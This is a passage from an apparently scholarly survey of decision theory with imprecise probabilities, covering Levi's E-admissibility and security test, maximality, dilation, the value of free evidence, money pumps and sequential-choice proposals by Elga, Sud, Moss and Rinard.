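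Levi's security test is harder to reconcile with the argument. Suppose that after heads the agent can take f or a sure 0.3. Both are E-admissible, and the security test selects the sure 0.3 because f may be worth only 0.25. Before the toss, both plans are E-admissible, but the test selects the plan to take f. That plan is worth 0.5 under every function, while the other may be worth only 0.275. The agent therefore plans to take f but takes the sure 0.3 after heads, as it would under Γ-maximin.

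Levi regards security as a harmless way of choosing among options that are already permissible. Steele, in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007), finds such a rule plausible but argues that it departs further from expected utility theory than giving up Ordering does. The example supports Steele's view. An agent that wants the protection Seidenfeld claims for Levi's theory has to either use E-admissibility without the security test or stop choosing afresh at each point. Walley's version, which applies security to the maximal options, leads to the same reversal.

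## Whether free information can be unwelcome

An agent that applies a security test may plan to take a gamble and then refuse it after seeing how a coin landed. If it foresees this, it may prefer not to see the coin. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that getting free information before a choice cannot lower the expected utility of an agent with a single probability function, so such an agent never has this reason to avoid information.

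Bradley and Steele (2016) illustrate the theorem with two urns in *Can free evidence be bad?* Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. The agent may bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't.

| | Urn X | Urn Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
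| Best option for each urn | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

An agent that doesn't know which urn the coin selected has to choose one row for both urns, so it bets and expects 1. If it learns the urn first, it can bet if the urn is X and decline if it is Y, which is worth 1.5 on average. The average can't be lower than without the information, because the agent could always ignore what it learned and stay in one row. The agent may still be disappointed, since its expectation falls from 1 to 0 if it learns that the urn is Y, but the theorem is about what it should expect before it looks.

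Information is free in Good's sense if learning it leaves the available options and their utilities unchanged. Someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* has good reason not to want to hear who did it, but this information isn't free, because hearing it would spoil the book. Good also assumes that the agent updates by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities it already had conditional on what it learns. An agent with a credal set can conditionalize each of its functions. Good's theorem then applies to each function, provided that the function also determines the later choice, but when the agent has several functions, any one of them may not determine that choice.

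### Seeing the coin before buying

In a 2004 paper, Seidenfeld compared Γ-maximin with E-admissibility in a decision tree where the first choice is whether to look at a coin. As before, f pays 1 if E happens, g pays 1 if it doesn't, and P(E) may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. The coin is fair and independent of E. The mixture m gives the agent f on heads and g on tails, and the mixture n does the reverse. Before the toss, both mixtures have an expected payoff of 0.5 under every probability function in the credal set.

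The agent can buy either mixture now for 0.40, for an expected net gain of 0.10. Or it can see the coin first and then either buy one of the mixtures at the lower price of 0.35 or take a sure 0.05. If the coin lands heads, the agent has these options:

| Option after heads | What the agent gets | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy m | f, minus 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
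| Buy n | g, minus 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Take the sure payment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After tails, m and n change places and the figures stay the same.

Γ-maximin requires the agent to take the 0.05 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that foresees this assigns a value of 0.05 to looking and 0.10 to buying now, so it buys now. It pays 0.05 more for the mixture m than the price after the toss, and it would buy early at any price below 0.45. Looking and then buying m, however the coin lands, is worth 0.15 under every function, but the agent knows that it would not go through with the purchase.

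E-admissibility forbids taking the sure payment of 0.05. The late menu is the original choice among f, g and h with 0.35 subtracted from each option, and the sure payment takes the place of h. Under every probability function, f or g is worth at least 0.5, so after the toss at least one of the mixtures is worth at least 0.15, which is more than the sure payment. An agent that follows E-admissibility will therefore buy a mixture if it looks, and it can expect 0.05 more by keeping to m then than by buying m now. This is why Seidenfeld's comparison favours E-admissibility.

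However, E-admissibility permits both mixtures after the toss. An agent might buy m after heads and n after tails, and so get f in both cases. Before the toss, this plan is worth only −0.10 if P(E) is 0.25. Someone who thought E unlikely, and could not rule out choosing this way, might want to buy now. Bradley and Steele criticize some of Seidenfeld's remarks on this ground. They compare the credal set to a committee, and point out that a member who favours looking because of what she would do afterwards does not control what the committee will do.

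So E-admissibility requires the agent to look only when it can count on making suitable choices later. Still, the agent cannot go badly wrong by looking, because every course of action that E-admissibility permits after the toss is part of a plan that is best under some probability function. Choosing f in both cases is best if P(E) is 0.5 or more, choosing g in both cases is best if P(E) is 0.5 or less, and keeping to one mixture is best if P(E) is exactly 0.5, where all of these plans tie at 0.15.

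### Maximality in the same tree

Seidenfeld uses this tree to compare E-admissibility with Γ-maximin, but we can also apply maximality to it. Maximality permits h, and it also permits the sure 0.05 after either result of the toss, because neither mixture is better than the sure 0.05 throughout the credal set.

An agent that follows maximality step by step may therefore look at the coin and take 0.05 whichever way it lands. Under every function in its credal set, looking and buying m has an expected value of 0.15, and buying m without looking has an expected value of 0.10. Maximality rules out looking and then taking the 0.05 either way when the agent chooses among all the plans at once, but it permits each step of that plan when the choices come one at a time.

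This is a shortfall in expectation rather than a certain loss, since someone who buys a mixture for 0.35 may win nothing and be 0.35 worse off. It also arises only if the agent takes the 0.05 after both heads and tails. The agent cannot defend that plan, but maximality cannot prevent it once the coin has landed. Maximality does permit the plan of taking the 0.05 after heads and buying n after tails, because for each rival plan, there is some function under which it does better.

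The tree gives E-admissibility an advantage without comparing h to a coin toss that the agent cannot have. Both mixtures are available before and after the toss, so a defender of maximality cannot call h reasonable here on the grounds that no mixture was available. They can reply only that the mixture is no longer a mixture once the coin has landed. That is true, but the agent knew this when it decided to look.

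### Removing the reverse mixture

Seidenfeld's second tree is the same except that n is not available. The agent can buy m now for 0.40, or see the coin and then either buy m for 0.35 or take the 0.05.

The late menu now has two options, so maximality and E-admissibility must permit the same choices from it. After heads, buying m means getting f for 0.35, which is better than 0.05 if P(E) is above 0.4 and worse if it is below. After tails, buying m means getting g for 0.35, which is better than 0.05 if P(E) is below 0.6 and worse if it is above. Both rules permit either option after either result.

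| Rule | Late choice, with m and n for sale | Late choice, with only m for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Take 0.05 | Take 0.05 |
| E-admissibility, then security | Buy m or n | Take 0.05 |
| E-admissibility | Buy m or n | Buy m or take 0.05 |
| Maximality | Buy m or n, or take 0.05 | Buy m or take 0.05 |

Levi's full rule now has the same problem as Γ-maximin. The security test, which uses lowest expected utility, compares −0.10 with 0.05 and selects the sure payment however the coin lands. An agent that foresees this will buy m for 0.40 and refuse to look, even though it could look and then buy m for less.

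An agent that follows E-admissibility without the security test may look and buy m, but the rule also permits it to take the 0.05 in both cases. It then gets 0.05 where it could have expected 0.15, as the agent that followed maximality did in the first tree. So E-admissibility's advantage in that tree depended on n being for sale, even for an agent that would always have bought m. When n is for sale, the sure payment is not best under any function, because n is good in exactly the cases where m is bad.

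### Dilation

Oddly, the information in these trees makes the agent's probabilities less precise. Let M be the event that m pays, which happens if the coin lands heads and E occurs, or if it lands tails and E doesn't. Before the toss, the probability of M is exactly 0.5. After heads it is P(E), and after tails it is 1 − P(E), so either way it ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call this dilation. An observation dilates an event if every possible result leaves the agent with a wider range of probabilities for that event.

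Their simplest example is a coin tossed twice. The agent gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss but has no idea how the tosses are related. They might always match or always differ. Once the agent sees the first toss, its probability for heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever way the first landed.

In both examples the agent doesn't know whether the result is good or bad news. Heads makes M more likely if P(E) is above 0.5 and less likely if it is below. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that strict dilation, in which the range widens at both ends, occurs only if the dependence is positive under some functions in the credal set and negative under others. They also report that if an agent has an imprecise probability for any event and can toss coins that are independent of it, some event will dilate. Such an agent therefore cannot avoid the problem by choosing its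 beliefs carefully.

Levi and Seidenfeld pointed out dilation to Good as a difficulty for his theorem, and he replied in 1974. Opinions about it still differ. Wasserman is among those who find it unacceptable that an agent can accept a gamble now and yet be certain not to accept it after the observation, whatever the result. The statistician Constantinos Goutis argued in a comment on the 1994 paper that dilation adds no new uncertainty. In his view, the agent was always unsure how the two events were related, and the precise probability of 0.5 for one of them hid this until the other was known.

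Goutis's explanation seems right, and it removes much of the mystery. The figure of 0.5 for M came from averaging a favourable case with an unfavourable one, and the agent never knew which was which. This makes dilation reasonable as a change in belief, but it doesn't make it reasonable to pay to avoid the change. The gamble Wasserman worries about is "unacceptable" only in the sense that its lowest expected utility has fallen below zero. An agent that follows either maximality or E-admissibility may still take it.

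Levi distinguishes imprecise from indeterminate probabilities. If the agent's probabilities are imprecise, it has a precise probability function that it has not yet identified, so further thought may narrow the range and remove the dilation, but an agent with indeterminate probabilities has no such function to identify.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue, more radically, that someone whose uncertainty takes the form of a set of probability functions is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to the prediction at hand, and that ignoring it avoids dilation. Ignoring the coin would work well in Seidenfeld's trees, where an agent that looked, disregarded the result and bought m would expect 0.15. But ignoring information after getting it is free, unlike paying not to get it. As Bradley and Steele remark, a sensible person who thought some free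 evidence unhelpful would disregard it rather than pay to remain ignorant.

### Choosing by the least informative probability

The second tree shows that a security test can make information unwelcome even when the test applies only to E-admissible options. By Seidenfeld's Result 3.3, information regains its value if the agent instead chooses among the E-admissible options using a least informative probability function in its credal set. Roughly, this is the function that comes closest to treating all the possibilities as equally likely.

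In the second tree, the least informative function gives E a probability of 0.5, so buying m for 0.35 is worth 0.15 after either result of the toss. This is more than the sure payment, so the agent will buy. It foresees this and therefore chooses to look at the result. More generally, Good's theorem applies because a single function now determines both the first choice and every later one.

For this to work, the agent has to keep updating the function it started with. Choosing a new least informative function after each observation can bring the problem back. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 0.7 chance of recovery. A test has two equally likely results, A and B, and the doctor doesn't know which is the better sign. The chance of recovery after A could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance after B is whatever makes the two average 0.7. Under the least informative function, the result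 is irrelevant and the chance stays at 0.7. But after either result, the range of possible chances is 0.5 to 0.9, and the least informative value in that range is 0.5.

Suppose the doctor can also take a bet that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the patient recovers. Before the test, the doctor values this bet at 0.10. A doctor who keeps the original function will still take it after seeing the result. One who chooses a new function will value the bet at −0.10 after either result and decline it. Before the test, that doctor would therefore pay up to 0.10 to bet without seeing the result.

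Even when the function is fixed, the remedy makes the agent choose exactly as it would if that function were its only one. An option with the highest expected utility under the chosen function is automatically E-admissible, so the first stage of the procedure never excludes anything the second would have selected. The agent may still describe its beliefs with a credal set, but the other functions in the set no longer affect its choices. This conflicts with Levi's reason for having a credal set, which was that no single function deserved to be the sole basis for choice.

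### Bradley and Steele's trilemma

Bradley and Steele present the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
2. Having incomplete preferences, of the kind that sets of probability and utility functions represent, is not irrational.
3. Every plausible decision theory for such preferences allows paying to avoid free evidence.

The example supporting the third claim uses different urns. The agent knows that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black and ten white, but it doesn't know how the colors are divided between the urns. If it doesn't learn which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is 0.5, and the bet that wins 3 or loses 1 is worth 1. If it learns the urn, the probability of black dilates to anything from 0 to 1, and the bet may be worth anything from −1 to 3. Γ-maximin then requires declining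 the bet, so an agent that follows it will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

Under maximality, an agent that knows the urn may either bet or decline. To decide whether to learn, the agent must value choices it cannot predict. Bradley and Steele propose assigning a set of values to learning under each function, with one value for every combination of later choices that the rule permits. Mrs. Black, a committee member who is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, would calculate as follows.

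| If the urn is X | If the urn is Y | Value of learning for Mrs. Black |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Decline | 1.5 |
| Bet | Bet | 1 |
| Decline | Decline | 0 |
| Decline | Bet | −0.5 |

Paying a small fee to avoid learning is worth slightly less than 1. Some of the values of learning are higher than that and some are lower. Bradley and Steele count one option as better than another only if, under every function, its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. Neither option meets that standard here, so maximality permits both learning and paying to avoid it.

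Maximality never requires an agent to refuse free evidence. Take any function in the credal set. Whatever the agent learns, the option that is then best under that function is maximal, so the agent may always choose it. By Good's theorem, doing so is worth at least as much under this function as choosing without the evidence. Refusing the evidence therefore cannot be better than every permitted combination of later choices, so learning is permissible. The proof uses only options that are best under some function, so it also works for E-admissibility.

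Bradley and Steele resolve the trilemma by weakening the first claim. On their view, a theory may permit refusing free evidence but should never require it. Maximality and E-admissibility meet this condition, but Γ-maximin does not. Levi's full rule also fails, because its security test makes refusal the only permissible choice in Seidenfeld's second tree.

The weaker condition is a fair minimum, but it protects the agent less than it seems to. It guarantees that the agent may look, but not that the agent will choose well afterwards. In Seidenfeld's first tree, someone who follows maximality may look and then take 0.05 in either case, which is worse under every function than not looking. E-admissibility rules this out, yet both rules satisfy the weaker condition. Bradley and Steele see little difference between the two rules, and note that they coincide in ordinary cases when the sets of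 probabilities and utilities are closed and convex. But that also requires the menu to include the relevant mixtures, and it includes none after the coin has landed.

They also hold that every plausible rule for imprecise probabilities sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. The procedure in Result 3.3 never permits this, so their claim depends on not counting it as a plausible rule of this kind. They could reasonably exclude it because it gives up imprecision when making choices. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, accepts that Good's theorem fails for imprecise probabilities and looks for the value of evidence instead in the principle that rational agents defer to their better-informed selves.

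An agent that keeps its whole credal set can benefit from free information only by relying on its later choices. In both of Seidenfeld's trees, maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to look at the coin and then buy m whatever it shows. This plan is worth more than buying without looking under every probability function in the set, but neither rule requires the agent to carry it out.

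## Sure losses and money pumps

An agent that looks at Seidenfeld's coin and then takes the 0.05 gets less than it could have expected. Other sequences of choices can leave an agent with less than it could have had for certain. This can happen in three ways:

- In a forced loss, the rule requires every step, and the agent finishes with something certainly worse than what it started with.
- In a permitted loss, the agent also finishes certainly worse off, but the rule only allows the steps and does not require them all.
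- In a forgone gain, the agent loses nothing it had, but the rule lets it turn down offers that would together have made it certainly better off.

Maximality and E-admissibility both prevent forced losses. Neither prevents the other two.

### Why neither rule forces a loss

A Dutch book is a collection of bets that loses money overall whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues call a bet favourable if it is the only permissible choice when the alternative is not to bet. Their proof that no finite collection of favourable bets is a Dutch book takes three steps:

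1. Suppose that a collection of bets loses in every state. Under any function P in the credal set, the collection then has a negative expected utility.
2. The collection's expected utility is the sum of the expected utilities of its bets, so at least one bet has a negative expected utility under P.
3. Not betting is worth 0, which is better than that bet under P. Both rules therefore permit not betting, so the bet is not favourable.

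Suppose a bookmaker sells f and g, the bets for and against E, for 0.6 each. Anyone who buys both pays 1.2 and gets back 1. If P(E) may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, both rules permit each purchase, because the expected value of either bet might be as high as 0.75. But neither purchase is favourable, because that value might be as low as 0.25. The rules make buying f or g mandatory only when its price is below 0.25, and at such prices the pair costs less than 0.5 and pays 1.

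This protection extends from bets to trades of any kind, including choices from larger menus. Suppose the agent picks any one function in its set and always chooses an option that is best under that function. Every menu has such an option, and both rules permit it. If the agent can always keep what it has, it never trades for something the function ranks lower, so it cannot finish with something that every function ranks below what it started with. Both rules therefore leave the agent a way to avoid a sure loss, whatever trades it is offered, but they do not require the agent to take it.

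### A pump for unsettled values

Two utility functions are enough for a money pump.

| Option | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| A− | 9 | −1 |

A− is A with a fee of 1, so A is better than A− under both functions. An agent starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B, then B for A−. The first trade is an improvement under u2 and the second under u1. Each menu has only two options, so maximality and E-admissibility agree, and both permit each trade. An agent that chooses step by step may therefore give up A and then pay 1 to get it back.

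If the agent applies either rule to whole plans instead, it compares three plans: keeping A, trading for B and stopping, and making both trades. Both rules permit the first two. They forbid the third because it leaves the agent with A− when it could have kept A.

The loss can exceed 1. Suppose the trader charges 1 for every swap, so that the agent goes from A to B minus 1, then to A minus 2, then to B minus 3, and so on. Each swap is an improvement of 9 under one of the two functions, so both rules permit it however much the agent has already paid. They would permit any fee up to 10 per swap.

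Knowing about the second offer in advance does not always protect the agent. If it were certain to accept A− later, both rules would forbid the first trade, because the agent would be trading A for A−. But both rules allow it either to keep B or to accept A− when the second offer comes. If the agent thinks it has at least a 1/11 chance of keeping B, the first trade is at least as good as keeping A under u2, and both rules permit the trade.

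### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

A trader could not rely on this pump, because the agent may stop at B. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concedes this and looks for a pump that forces the agent to pay. He starts by arguing that the agent should not make the first trade at all:

1. An agent that trades A for B and then B for A−, knowing what is on offer, makes an irrational sequence of choices.
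2. If its beliefs and preferences are not irrational, at least one choice in the sequence must be.
3. The second choice is not irrational. The agent prefers neither B nor A− to the other, and only the options still available should matter.
4. The first choice is therefore irrational if the agent goes on to take A−.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The first choice is therefore irrational even if the agent would have kept B.

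The conclusion is that an agent must take precautions. It must not give up an option if the only possible later results are a worse version of that option and something it does not prefer to the original.

Gustafsson then builds a pump for agents that take this precaution. Let A−− be A with a fee of 2, worth 8 under u1 and −2 under u2. Let B− be B with a fee of 1, worth −1 under u1 and 9 under u2. The agent holds A, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one.

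| Offer | If the agent declines | What precaution requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A− | The trader makes offer 2 | Accept |
| 2. A−− | The trader makes offer 3 | Nothing |
| 3. B | The trader makes offer 4 | Accept |
| 4. B− | The agent keeps A | Nothing |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it might take B− or keep A, because it prefers neither. So declining the third offer might leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. Precaution therefore requires it to accept B. At the second offer, the agent is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and might take either. Declining the first offer might then leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A−. It therefore accepts A−, although it could have kept A by declining every offer.

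Two further principles turn this into an argument that incomplete preferences are irrational. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, so it does not matter that nobody is likely to meet this trader. Gustafsson also assumes that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally later, at least at points it can reach without an irrational choice. Finally, he assumes that if two options are unranked when a small fee is added to one, they are also unranked when some small fee is added to the other, as is true of A and B.

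Neither rule includes the precaution, and without it the pump does not force an agent to pay. Suppose, for example, that at the first offer the agent thinks that if it declines, it has a 1/12 chance of ending up with B and will otherwise end up with A−−. Declining is then at least as good as A− under u2, so both rules permit it. The argument therefore depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences has to take the precaution.

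One objection is that an agent may know how it settles such choices, and if it is certain that it would keep B, it seems to have no reason to refuse to trade A for B. Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do. If the objector means that the agent would be irrational to depart from its usual way of settling choices, the objection denies that only the available options matter. The reply is valid, but it shows how demanding the precaution is. Both rules permit the plan of trading A for B and then stopping, but the precaution forbids the trade even when the agent is certain that it would stop there.

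The second premise is also open to doubt. Someone who accepts incomplete preferences may think that two choices can be unreasonable together even though each is reasonable by itself. Gustafsson answers that an agent can only make one choice at a time, so a ban on a sequence is useless if it never forbids any choice in the sequence. If the ban does forbid the last choice, then that choice is irrational. This is a good reply to anyone who also holds that past offers are irrelevant, but it has less force against someone who thinks that having given up A is a reason to refuse A−.

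Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options when one compares them, so completeness does not require an agent to have thought about every pair, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. But this does not make completeness easier to satisfy for someone like Sen's Ashraf, who has compared his two options carefully and still ranks neither above the other.

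The argument gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other. It uses only pairwise comparisons, and it counts against incomplete preferences whichever rule the agent follows.

### Turning down a sure gain

Unsettled beliefs lead to a similar problem. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines an agent that cares only about money and is offered two bets, one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if a proposition H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows about both offers in advance, and its beliefs about H do not change between them. Suppose its probability for H may be anything from 0.1 to 0.8.

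| Plan | H true | H false | Expected utility, P(H) = 0.1 | P(H) = 0.5 | P(H) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only the first | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Accept only the second | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a single probability for H accepts the first bet if that probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, so it never refuses both. Maximality and E-admissibility also forbid refusing both when they are applied to the four plans. But when they are applied to each offer separately, they permit refusing it, because the first bet is bad if H is likely and the second is bad if H is unlikely. An agent that chooses step by step may therefore refuse both bets and pass up a sure $5.

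Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this. He considers several ways to avoid it, rejects them all, and concludes that a rational agent must have precise probabilities. One way is to evaluate each bet using the midpoint of the agent's range, here 0.45, at which both bets are worth taking. But then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would have to be worth exactly $45 to the agent. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could support that price.

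Elga admits that he has no further argument that refusing both bets is irrational, and can only ask readers to imagine someone doing it. He reports that Levi accepted that his own theory could permit refusing both bets. Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability function in both choices, and thought that requiring it would make judgements of probability too rigid over time.

An agent that refuses both bets still has everything it started with, but whether this helps Levi depends on where the agent starts. Suppose it already holds both bets, which together guarantee $5, and someone offers to take the first one back for nothing. Both rules let the agent give it up, because the second bet alone is worth more than $5 if P(H) is above 0.6. They then let it give up the second, because that bet is worth less than nothing if P(H) is below 0.4. The agent has again chosen to go without each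 bet, and this time it has given away $5. If the rules are at fault for permitting this loss, it is hard to excuse them for letting the agent pass up the same $5 by refusing both bets.

Even a rule that forbids every dominated option on every menu can allow a series of choices with a dominated result. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the agent never chooses between refusing both bets and accepting both. At the first offer, the agent decides only about the first bet, and by the second offer, one of those two plans is no longer available.

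### What foresight changes

Elga at first counted Γ-maximin among the rules that permit refusing both bets, but his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) corrects this for agents that look ahead. After accepting the first bet, an agent that follows Γ-maximin will accept the second, because a sure $5 is better than a bet that may be worth −$5. After refusing the first bet, it will refuse the second, which may be worth −$7.50. So at the first offer it is choosing between a sure $5 and nothing, and it accepts. Levi's security test gives the same result when the agent applies it to its total holdings, although the same test made free information unwelcome.

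Chandler shows that foresight does not rescue maximality or E-admissibility. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to accept or refuse the second bet, whatever it does about the first. If P(H) is 0.8, refusing the first bet is better by $5, so both rules permit it. The agent may then refuse the second bet as well. (Chandler's printed calculation uses a function under which H is certainly false, and accepting the first bet is then better. The proof works with the other function in his example, under which H is certainly true.)

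The rules differ here because, under Γ-maximin, the choice about a bet depends on what the agent already holds. The second bet is more attractive to an agent that has the first, since each bet covers the other's losses. Under maximality and E-admissibility, holding the first bet makes no difference to the choice about the second.

*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) proposes an additional test that does protect the agent. An agent that accepts the first bet will complete a permissible plan whatever it does next, while an agent that refuses the first bet might go on to refuse both. Sud's rule therefore requires accepting the first bet. He proves that the rule prevents dominated results in any finite series of choices between two bets at a time, if all the bets are on the same proposition and the agent knows in advance which choices it will face.

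### When no first choice is safe

Hammond had already argued against Levi's rule in 1988, using a sequence of choices. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, treats Hammond's and Elga's examples as versions of one problem but notes that Sud's test does not solve Hammond's version. In that version, whatever the agent does first, it may go on to complete a plan that is never best.

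Sud describes a case with this structure in a note, where the agent must add a small bonus to one of two incomparable bets and then choose between them. We can illustrate it with f and g and a bonus of 0.1. These figures are not Hammond's.

| First choice | Second choice | Permissible second choices | Possible sure shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to f | f + 0.1, or g | Both | Takes g, could have had g + 0.1 |
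| Add 0.1 to g | f, or g + 0.1 | Both | Takes f, could have had f + 0.1 |

With P(E) anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, g is still better than f + 0.1 if P(E) is below 0.45, and f is better than g + 0.1 if P(E) is above 0.55. Each choice is between two options, so the rules agree again. Whichever bet the agent adds 0.1 to, both rules let it take the other one and lose the 0.1.

In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley discusses a version for unsettled values that he credits to Brian Hedden. One box holds tickets for a safari, and another holds tickets for a scuba holiday. On Monday, the agent puts $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday it chooses a box to take. It cannot rank the two holidays, and adding $50 to either does not change that. If it puts the money in the safari box and then takes the scuba box, it gets a scuba holiday when it could have had the same holiday and $50.

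This puzzle arises even when the agent knows what is in the boxes, unlike Hare's, in which the boxes are closed. Bradley presents it as a conflict between three claims: that preferences can be incomplete, that an agent may choose any option to which it prefers no other, and that it may not take the box without the money. Elga would reject the first claim, and Hedden seems to reject the third. Bradley rejects the second, so he holds that a maximal option can be impermissible. Switching to E-admissibility would not resolve the conflict, because E-admissibility, like maximality, permits either box on Tuesday.

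Larger menus cause trouble even without a bonus. In Sud's example, a contestant on a game show chooses one of three doors and then one of three more, and collects the prizes behind both. The prizes depend on a proposition q, whose probability may be anything from 0 to 1.

| Door | Prize if q is true | Prize if q is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $5 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $8 | $7 |
| 4 | $4 | −$4 |
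| 5 | −$4 | $4 |
| 6 | $2 | $2 |

Each door is best on its own menu for some probability of q, so both rules permit every door. But each of the first three doors can lead to a dominated total. Doors 1 and 5 together pay $5 or $9, and doors 3 and 5 pay $4 or $11, both worse than the $7 or $12 from doors 2 and 6. Doors 2 and 4 pay $9 or $6, which is worse than the $10 or $9 from doors 3 and 6. The contestant cannot guard against this by choosing the first door carefully, because both rules permit any of the last three doors afterwards.

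### Repeating a menu

E-admissibility has done no better than maximality in any of these examples. The two rules differ only when a menu has an option that is maximal but never best. The following examples are invented for this comparison.

Suppose the agent chooses twice from f, g and h, and the same event E determines the payoffs both times. As before, h pays a sure 0.4 and P(E) may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Maximality permits h both times, for a sure total of 0.8, although choosing f once and g once would pay a sure 1. E-admissibility never permits h from this menu, so an agent that follows it will choose f twice, g twice or one of each, and none of these combinations is dominated.

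After a hundred choices from this menu, an agent that always took h would have 40, and one that alternated between f and g would have 50. If the agent compares whole plans before making its two choices, maximality forbids taking h twice, because taking f and then g is better under every probability function in the credal set. Maximality still permits taking f once and h once, because no single plan is better under every function, although under each function some plan is better.

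Now suppose the agent chooses from the same options in pairs, first between f and h and then between g and h. E-admissibility permits h both times, because h is better than f if E is unlikely enough and better than g if E is likely enough, and the agent's set of probabilities allows both. The agent may again finish with 0.8 when choosing f and then g would have paid 1.

E-admissibility can also permit a pair of choices that is certain to pay less than another pair, even when the full menu is available both times. If h is replaced with a sure payment of 0.6, which is best when P(E) is between 0.4 and 0.6, both rules permit all three options. An agent that takes f the first time and g the second gets a sure 1, but it could have received 1.2 by taking the sure payment twice.

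| Menus offered | A dominated result | What the agent could have had | Does maximality permit it? | Does E-admissibility permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, g and h, twice | h twice, for 0.8 | 1 | Yes | No |
| f and h, then g and h | h twice, for 0.8 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| f, g and a sure 0.6, twice | f then g, for 1 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |

Every E-admissible option is maximal, so an agent that applies E-admissibility at each step can never reach a dominated result that maximality would have prevented. The first row shows that maximality can allow a dominated result that E-admissibility prevents. This advantage is narrow, because a trader who wants the agent to take h twice only has to remove g from the first menu and f from the second.

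An agent that used a single function for all its choices would avoid every loss in the table. If each choice is best under that function, their total is too, so no other total can be better under every function. E-admissibility requires each choice to be best under some function, but it lets the agent use a different function for each menu.

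## Letting earlier choices bind later ones

To avoid dominated results, an agent could keep using one function, look ahead to its later choices, or remember what it has turned down.

### Keeping to one function

Sarah Moss proposes that an agent with a credal set "identifies with" one probability function in the set and chooses whatever is best under it. The agent may later identify with another function, but Moss thinks this happens rarely, and never systematically or as a strategy. Elga's two bets come so close together that the agent will normally use the same function for both, and so will accept at least one.

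The agent need not foresee later offers or remember earlier ones, as long as it keeps using the same function. But Moss does not forbid switching functions, and an agent whose probability for H switches from 0.7 to 0.3 between the bets will refuse both. *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* discusses a looser proposal from Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), in which the agent adopts a precise function when it has to decide and then abandons it. If the agent adopts an unrelated function for the second bet, it may again refuse both.

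Moss says little about what identification is. Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) defends Moss's solution and tries to work out what identification must be for that solution to succeed. On a related view, which Bradley finds in work by J. R. G. Williams, choosing an option removes from the set every function under which that option is not best. Refusing the first bet would then remove every function that gives H a probability below 0.6, and the agent would have to accept the second bet. This prevents the loss, but the agent has changed its beliefs about H without learning anything about H.

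### Judging the whole sequence

Susanna Rinard, in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015), treats credal sets as supervaluationists treat vague words. Supervaluationists hold that someone is determinately tall if they count as tall on every acceptable way of making "tall" precise. If they count as tall on only some, it is indeterminate whether they are tall. On her view, an action is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every probability function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible under every one. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible.

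For each of Elga's bets, it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse. But refusing both is determinately impermissible, because no function permits that combination. To reach this verdict, the agent has to assess its two refusals as one compound action.

This verdict gives the agent little guidance at the second bet. Even if the agent has already refused the first, whether it may refuse the second, considered by itself, is still indeterminate. Rinard thinks we should not demand that every action be either permissible or impermissible. That may be right about the word "permissible", but the agent still has to decide whether its earlier refusal should affect what it does now.

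### Looking ahead

Sud wanted a rule that forbids refusing both bets but does not make past choices relevant. His rule assumes that the agent knows which choices lie ahead, will stay rational, and will not change its values or get new evidence about the bets. The agent may choose an option if it meets two conditions:

1. The option begins at least one plan that is E-admissible among the plans still available.
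2. The option is not "sequence-dominated". An option is sequence-dominated if permissible later choices could turn it into a plan that is not E-admissible, while some other option would lead to an E-admissible plan whatever permissible choices followed.

The definition is not circular, because the agent can start from the last choice and work backwards.

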